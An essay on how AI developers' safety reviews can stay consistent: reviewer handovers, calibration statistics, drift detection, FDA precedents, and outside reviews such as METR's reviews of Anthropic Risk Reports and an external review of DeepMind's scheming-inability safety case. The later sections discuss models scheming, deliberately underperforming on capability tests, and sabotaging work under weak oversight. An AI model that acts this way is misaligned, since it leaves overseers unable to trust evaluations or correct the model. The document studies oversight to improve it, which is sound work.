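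This works only if reviewers have recorded their views separately and with dates. ICLR had thousands of written reviews to go back to, but a safety panel that records only its final joint verdict would have to start collecting individual reviews.

### A handover procedure

Under the FDA device centre's *Management of Review Staff Changes During the Review of a Premarket Submission*, a reviewer who takes over partway through should generally follow the predecessor's decisions and advice. A new reviewer who thinks the centre has asked for too much or too little data must get a supervisor's agreement before raising it with the company. The documents go into the review's file. If the lead reviewer has changed, the supervisor also records why.

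AI reviewers could adopt most of this, but the supervisor's role needs to change because a supervisor at an AI developer may have shares in the company, whereas an FDA supervisor doesn't profit from selling the device. A newcomer should therefore be able to take a concern straight to the person named in the reopening clause, who has no part in launching the model.

The procedure could have five parts:

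1. Reviewers write down the reasons for each decision on the day they make it. They don't wait until someone is leaving.
2. The team keeps a list of open issues, with the evidence for each and what would resolve it. Someone outside the team holds a copy, so nobody can quietly delete an objection after its author has gone.
3. The newcomer judges a set of calibration cases, which are past or invented cases with a recorded verdict, before discussing them with the predecessor.
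4. The two then work together for at least a week if they can. If the predecessor has already gone, a deputy who has followed the review takes that place.
5. The newcomer may reopen a settled entry on the criteria sheet only on the grounds the sheet allows. Simply reading a phrase differently is not enough.

The calibration cases come before the overlap because a newcomer who spends a week with the predecessor first may learn that person's mistakes along with the job. The third part would then measure how well the newcomer had copied the predecessor.

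Suppose the tester for Heron 2, the invented model from the criteria sheet, leaves in April. The list of open issues might include this entry:

> The tester opened Issue 2 on 4 April. Heron 2 solved 8 of the 50 hacking tasks but gave up early on 6 others, possibly because a tool failed. The six transcripts and the server logs should be checked to find out whether one did. If so, the affected tasks should be repeated under the original conditions. Only the judge may close the issue.

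A newcomer who saw only the score of 8 would pass Heron 2, since the limit is 10. But if a tool had failed and Heron 2 solved all six tasks on the second attempt, its score would be 14 and it would fail.

The fifth part does not require the newcomer to agree with everything the predecessor did. If the predecessor never decided whether a certain kind of answer counts as help, the newcomer has to decide. No one should have to sign a verdict they believe is wrong. A newcomer who thinks the agreed standard is too weak can record a dissent, propose a change for the next review or step aside. If the newcomer has evidence of a serious danger, the reopening clause already allows an immediate block.

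### Testing the newcomer on old cases

Suppose the new judge for Heron 2 rereads the files of 20 earlier reviews without seeing the verdicts. The newcomer agrees with the predecessor on 15 of them:

| | Newcomer blocks | Newcomer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor blocked | 7 | 1 |
| Predecessor passed | 4 | 8 |

The two reviewers agree 75% of the time and would agree 49% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51. The newcomer looks stricter, blocking 11 models where the predecessor blocked 8. In four of the five disagreements, only the newcomer blocked the model.

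Luck could easily produce this pattern. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one would be:

*p* = 2 × [C(5, 4) + C(5, 5)] / 2⁵ = 12/32, or about 0.38

The developer therefore can't conclude that the newcomer is stricter, but it can't conclude that the standard is unchanged either, because the test has almost no power with so few disagreements. Even if the newcomer had been stricter in all five, *p* would have been 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 60 cases and the same proportions, there would be 15 disagreements, with the newcomer stricter in 12, and *p* would be about 0.04.

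Most developers don't have 60 comparable reviews. They could add invented cases or divide old reviews into smaller judgements, such as whether a transcript gives an attacker real help. But judgements from the same review are not fully independent, so 60 transcripts from six models would provide less information than 60 separate reviews.

With only 20 cases, the developer will learn more from reading the five disagreements than from the *p*-value. The newcomer and the predecessor might find the following:

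- In two cases, the newcomer counted a partly correct set of instructions as dangerous help, and the predecessor did not. The written rule is unclear, so they should settle its meaning before the newcomer judges Heron 2.
- In one case, the newcomer noticed that a filter had been running during the capability test and had lowered the score. The predecessor missed this, so the developer should reopen that verdict.
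- In one case, both understood the rule and the evidence but weighed a borderline result differently. They should record the difference and leave it.
- In the case that the newcomer passed and the predecessor blocked, the newcomer had missed a transcript. More practice should help.

If the developer had simply told the newcomer to be more lenient, the two would have agreed more often, but no one would have discovered the missed filter.

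To check their own consistency, the predecessor could also judge the same 20 files again before leaving, without seeing the original verdicts. If they reversed four of them, five disagreements with a newcomer would be unremarkable. The files should leave out anything that happened after release, since a newcomer who knows that a model later caused trouble will find it easier to be strict.

### What fresh reviewers add

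New reviewers have the advantage of having no past decisions to defend. The engineers who accepted the first damaged seal on the space shuttle had reasons to accept the next one, but someone reading the design rules for the first time would have seen that they allowed no damage at all. In the patent data, the newest examiners searched more and rejected more, which is consistent with this advantage, although they also had more time and closer supervision.

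New reviewers may also resist capture, in which reviewers come to see decisions the way the company they review does. A reviewer who has worked with the same developer for years may trust its engineers and accept explanations that a new reviewer would check. Partly for this reason, US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

A developer could get some of these benefits without waiting for people to quit. It could replace one member of a three-person panel each year, so that two always remember how the panel handled the previous year's difficult cases. It could also ask an outsider to read one finished review in ten and look for errors that the regular panel has stopped noticing.

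Gradual replacement can still let the standard drift. Suppose each newcomer blocks 3% more of the archived cases than the person before. Comparing each newcomer with their predecessor would not detect such a small difference, but after five replacements the panel would be blocking 15% more. Each newcomer should therefore judge some of the same cases as the original panel, and their verdicts should be compared with the original ones.

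## Checking past decisions for drift and settling disputes

A developer can compare new verdicts with old ones only if someone has kept the old ones and the reasons for them. Even the FDA, which has judged drugs for decades, makes little use of its own past reasoning. Perrine Janiaud of Stanford University and colleagues, some of them FDA staff, showed this in a study of "close calls", drugs that the agency first rejected for weak evidence and later approved.

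HealthDay's *Precedent needed for FDA approval decisions when evidence lacking* (2021) reports that 117 of 912 applications from 2013 to 2018 went through several rounds of review, 22 of them mainly because the FDA doubted that the drug worked. In 15 of the 22 cases, the company then supplied new trials, corrected data or new analyses. In the other seven, it supplied nothing new, and the FDA approved the drug after reinterpreting the original evidence. None of the decisions cited the reasoning in an earlier one.

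According to Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline*, the FDA sometimes changed its verdict after a different division took over the application. In two cases, the company moved the FDA towards approval by citing the agency's own past decisions.

The seven approvals were not necessarily mistakes, because a second reading of the evidence can be better than the first. The study also covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it cannot show whether the agency refused others with similar evidence. The FDA's staff could not easily have checked that either, because they had no system for finding similar cases.

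### Should past verdicts bind later ones?

Janiaud and colleagues want the FDA to build a searchable database of its decisions and to expect officials to cite them. Schneider (2021) reports in *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* that they compare this to case law, in which judges use and cite earlier judges' arguments. Without such a system, much of the agency's knowledge of its past decisions is in its staff's memories, and the agency loses it when they leave. Global Genes' *FDA Should Look to Past Precedents When Applying Flexibility to Approvals* (2021) also reports the researchers' argument that citing precedents would make decisions more predictable and protect public trust.

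The main objection to following precedent is that it entrenches mistakes. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm based on a surrogate endpoint, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against approval and the other was uncertain. Under a strict rule of precedent, the next company whose drug improved the same surrogate could have demanded approval on the same basis, whether or not the first approval was right.

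Companies also have a reason to cite only lenient decisions, so a useful database has to include refusals as well as approvals. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept its rejection letters confidential, so a company looking for precedents would have found far more approvals than refusals.

AI reviewers could avoid much of this by considering past decisions without treating them as binding. They would cite the most similar cases, including at least one that went the other way, and explain any departure. Suppose reviewers passed Heron 1 without testing its filter on spoken requests, because few customers used speech. If Heron 2's filter is also untested on speech but half its customers use it, that reason no longer applies, so the earlier verdict doesn't either. Reviewers should also mark verdicts that later proved wrong, so that nobody relies on them.

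### Separating drift from a change in the cases

Zhu's silent revision rate measures unannounced changes to a framework's text, but drift can occur while the text stays the same. Researchers can look for such drift by coding the basis for past decisions. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* did this for new drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. The share of approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, fell from 81% to 53%. But the share supported by a trial lasting at least six months rose from 26% to 46%, so the evidence weakened in one respect and strengthened in another.

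The FDA was also approving a different mix of drugs, with more in special programmes for serious or rare diseases. The study suggests that both the mix and the standards changed. A change in the mix alone can look like drift. In an invented AI example, reviewers order outside tests for 90% of major new models and 40% of minor updates. If minor updates grow from 20% to 60% of all reviews, the overall share of models with outside tests falls from 80% to 60%, even though the standards are the same. Reviewers should therefore compare similar models with each other.

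### Finding drift with a dozen models a year

The FDA makes enough decisions for researchers to see trends, but an AI developer might review only 12 models a year, so a count of blocked models will rarely be informative. If reviewers normally block a quarter of models, a year with no blocks would happen by luck about 3% of the time, which makes it a fairly good warning sign. But if drift reduced the rate to one in ten, a year with no blocks would still happen only 28% of the time, so the count usually wouldn't reveal the change.

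A developer can check a whole panel the same way it can check a new judge, by having it re-judge old cases. Reviewers could apply current practice to the 24 files from the last two years. Under the same statistical test, six verdicts would have to change, all in the same direction, before chance became an unlikely explanation (*p* = 2 × ½⁶, or about 0.03). That is a quarter of the files, so this method detects only a large shift. Old files may also lack evidence that reviewers now expect, which would make current practice look stricter than it is.

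A developer can slip old transcripts into its reviews, but an entire calibration case is hard to hide because its reviewers know which models the company is building. A government institute that sees many companies' models would find it easier to hide a complete case. Suppose each review includes 30 old transcripts, and the original graders counted half as giving an attacker real help. The margin of error on that share is about 18 percentage points for one review and about 5 for a year's 360 transcripts, if the transcripts are all different and the graders' errors are independent. This can catch a moderate change in grading, but it does not test how the judge turns grades into a verdict.

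Another method is to record the direction of every reversal and whether new evidence prompted it, as Janiaud and colleagues did. A developer might have only three reversals in a year, and all three would favour release by chance one time in eight, even without drift. Developers also mostly challenge refusals, so reversals will tend to favour release anyway. With so few cases, someone should read each one, as well as the requests for reversal that reviewers turned down.

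The remaining method, which works even for a single model, is for an auditor to compare the written criterion with the reason given for the verdict. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports that about 10% of 210 drugs approved by the FDA from 2018 to 2021 had a pivotal trial that missed its main endpoint. The agency may have had good reasons, such as strong results in another trial, and an auditor can ask for them in each case. *An open science pathway for drug marketing authorization* gives the example of esketamine, a drug for treatment-resistant depression. The FDA decided afterwards that a trial of maintenance treatment could replace a second successful short-term trial.

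This comparison is less useful when the criterion is vague, because almost any reason fits "sufficiently minimize". It will also miss cases where a reviewer writes down an acceptable reason but decided for a different one.

Anthropic's policy requires some routine checking of past decisions. Under version 3.4, each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report and whether certain decisions to use models internally still look reasonable in light of new information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes one result. Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This corrected a factual mistake but did not test whether Anthropic's standard for calling a risk "low" had moved, which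 is harder for the company to judge by itself.

### Who can dispute a verdict

A drug company that disagrees with an FDA division can use the agency's formal dispute resolution procedure to appeal to the official above the division, and then to officials higher up. The official considers only the evidence the division had, so a company with new data has to return to the division. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days, but its dispute with the drug company Amarin lasted more than ten months.

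The FDA can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, but it does not have to follow their vote. Three advisers resigned after the FDA approved Aduhelm against their committee's advice. Schneider notes that one of them, Joel Perlmutter, later wrote the editorial published with Janiaud's study. Because the committee's vote was public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers, and critics had a reason to demand an explanation.

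The FDA's appeals process exists mainly for companies that think the agency has been too strict. A developer that reviews its own model needs such a process less, because its leaders can already overrule the reviewers. Reviewers and outsiders who think the developer has been too lenient need one most.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy, make the final decision about a Risk Report after receiving it with internal feedback. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. The same officer interprets the policy, approves releases and receives reports of breaches, but staff can also report to an executive outside that officer's chain of command, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

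These protections are more useful to someone who thinks Anthropic broke a rule than to a reviewer who accepts that everyone followed the rules but thinks the verdict is wrong. The yearly outside check that Anthropic plans to commission has the same limit, because it will cover procedure, not the substance of decisions. A developer could add something like an advisory committee, with a few outside experts who vote on disputed cases before release. The developer's leaders could still overrule the committee, but they would have to publish the vote and a written answer to it.

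### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has been Anthropic's main outside critic. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit agreed with the company's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original and one of a revised draft, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revised draft. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued in that section that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Publishing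 both reviews with a list of differences let readers see which of METR's judgements had changed.

The August report produced a sharper disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

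*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how uncertain the company was.

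Anthropic had also changed its policy's threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. Version 3.4 makes clear that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained the change openly, arguing that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. But it makes the threshold harder to cross, and the threshold helps determine when outside review is compulsory.

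That duty applies only when two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses the threshold, which GovAI calls a very high bar. The second is that the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. Otherwise, outside review is voluntary unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board.

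Since 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request reviews, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. In August, the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of that month's report, and thought it should request one next time. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, but if the trust doesn't use its power to request reviews, that power gives little assurance about a report Anthropic would rather keep private.

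### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined that safety case without the developer's internal documents.

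The safety case has two main premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, as tests suggested. If the first premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, however badly Gemini did on the tests.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four months of full-time work in total. They read it separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing each other. They then mapped ways the model could cause harm, searched for counterexamples to each premise and built three arguments against the case.

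Their best counterexample to the first premise was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. They also cited a faulty software release that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. That example is weaker because the loss fell short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, but they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary oversight without expert stealth.

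The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The safety case did not rule out that Gemini had deliberately underperformed, or specify what would make the argument expire. An expiry condition matters for drift because developers try to make models more aware of their situation, so an argument that was sound for one model may not hold for its successor.

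Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach that helps to find flaws but does not give a balanced assessment. Some of them had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified one claim and could comment on a draft, but there was little discussion between the two sides, and some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. The reviewers judged the safety case as if it had supported a release, but they could not establish whether it had. If it was only a research exercise, some of their criticisms are too demanding.

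### Has an outside review changed a release?

No outside review of a risk report or safety case is publicly known to have blocked, delayed or changed a model's release. The clearest effects so far have been on Anthropic's documents and perhaps on one of its ratings. Anthropic first argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but ai.rud.is describes the August rating of "low" as unchanged. If both accounts are accurate, the company raised its estimate between February and August, and METR's criticism is a plausible reason.

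Timing explains much of the lack of influence. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and mostly cover models already in use. In a full outside review, reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, after the company's leaders have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to try to complete the outside review before the board sees the report, but the review would still not come before a model's release.

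METR (2026) examined one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. It had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. By comparison, Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for one safety case. An evaluator with ten days may find an obvious problem but has little time to test the developer's whole argument.

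Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models on 30 November, 25 days after METR published its assessment of automated research, but no public evidence connects the two. By contrast, OpenAI restricted a release in June at the US government's request.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that six people received access, company computers, and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses.

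The terms have varied a good deal from one review to another.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Edit the summary, with METR approving the final version |
| August report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Veto or redact it |
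| August report's section on automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Redact it, with METR free to disclose that |
| Full outside review under version 3.4 | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Prevent disclosure of confidential information |
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | The reviewers themselves | Comment on a draft |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a draft before anyone asks.

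Even without a veto, Anthropic could limit what METR published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help rival developers. That concern is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

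METR did not charge for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. This removes one reason to please Anthropic, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to do its work. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who are related to, live with or are romantically involved with its staff, but not friends of staff.

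Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it cannot stop a release. It is harder to assess whether METR is too close to the companies it reviews. METR has twice published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome, which is some evidence of candour, but outsiders cannot know what a more distant reviewer would have written. Distant reviewers are also scarce. One contributor to the California report by Ziosi and others, which calls for stronger outside assessment, has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

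Government reviewers face these problems too. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work, and Perlmutter called on Congress in an editorial to fund the agency fully instead. A public body can also stop publishing its results, as the US testing centre did.

Developers could pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose the evaluator for each model, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing one company. The contract could list the kinds of information the developer may redact. If the developer and evaluator disagreed about a redaction, a third party with access to the full text, such as a government institute, could decide whether it concealed a trade secret or a reason to doubt the verdict.
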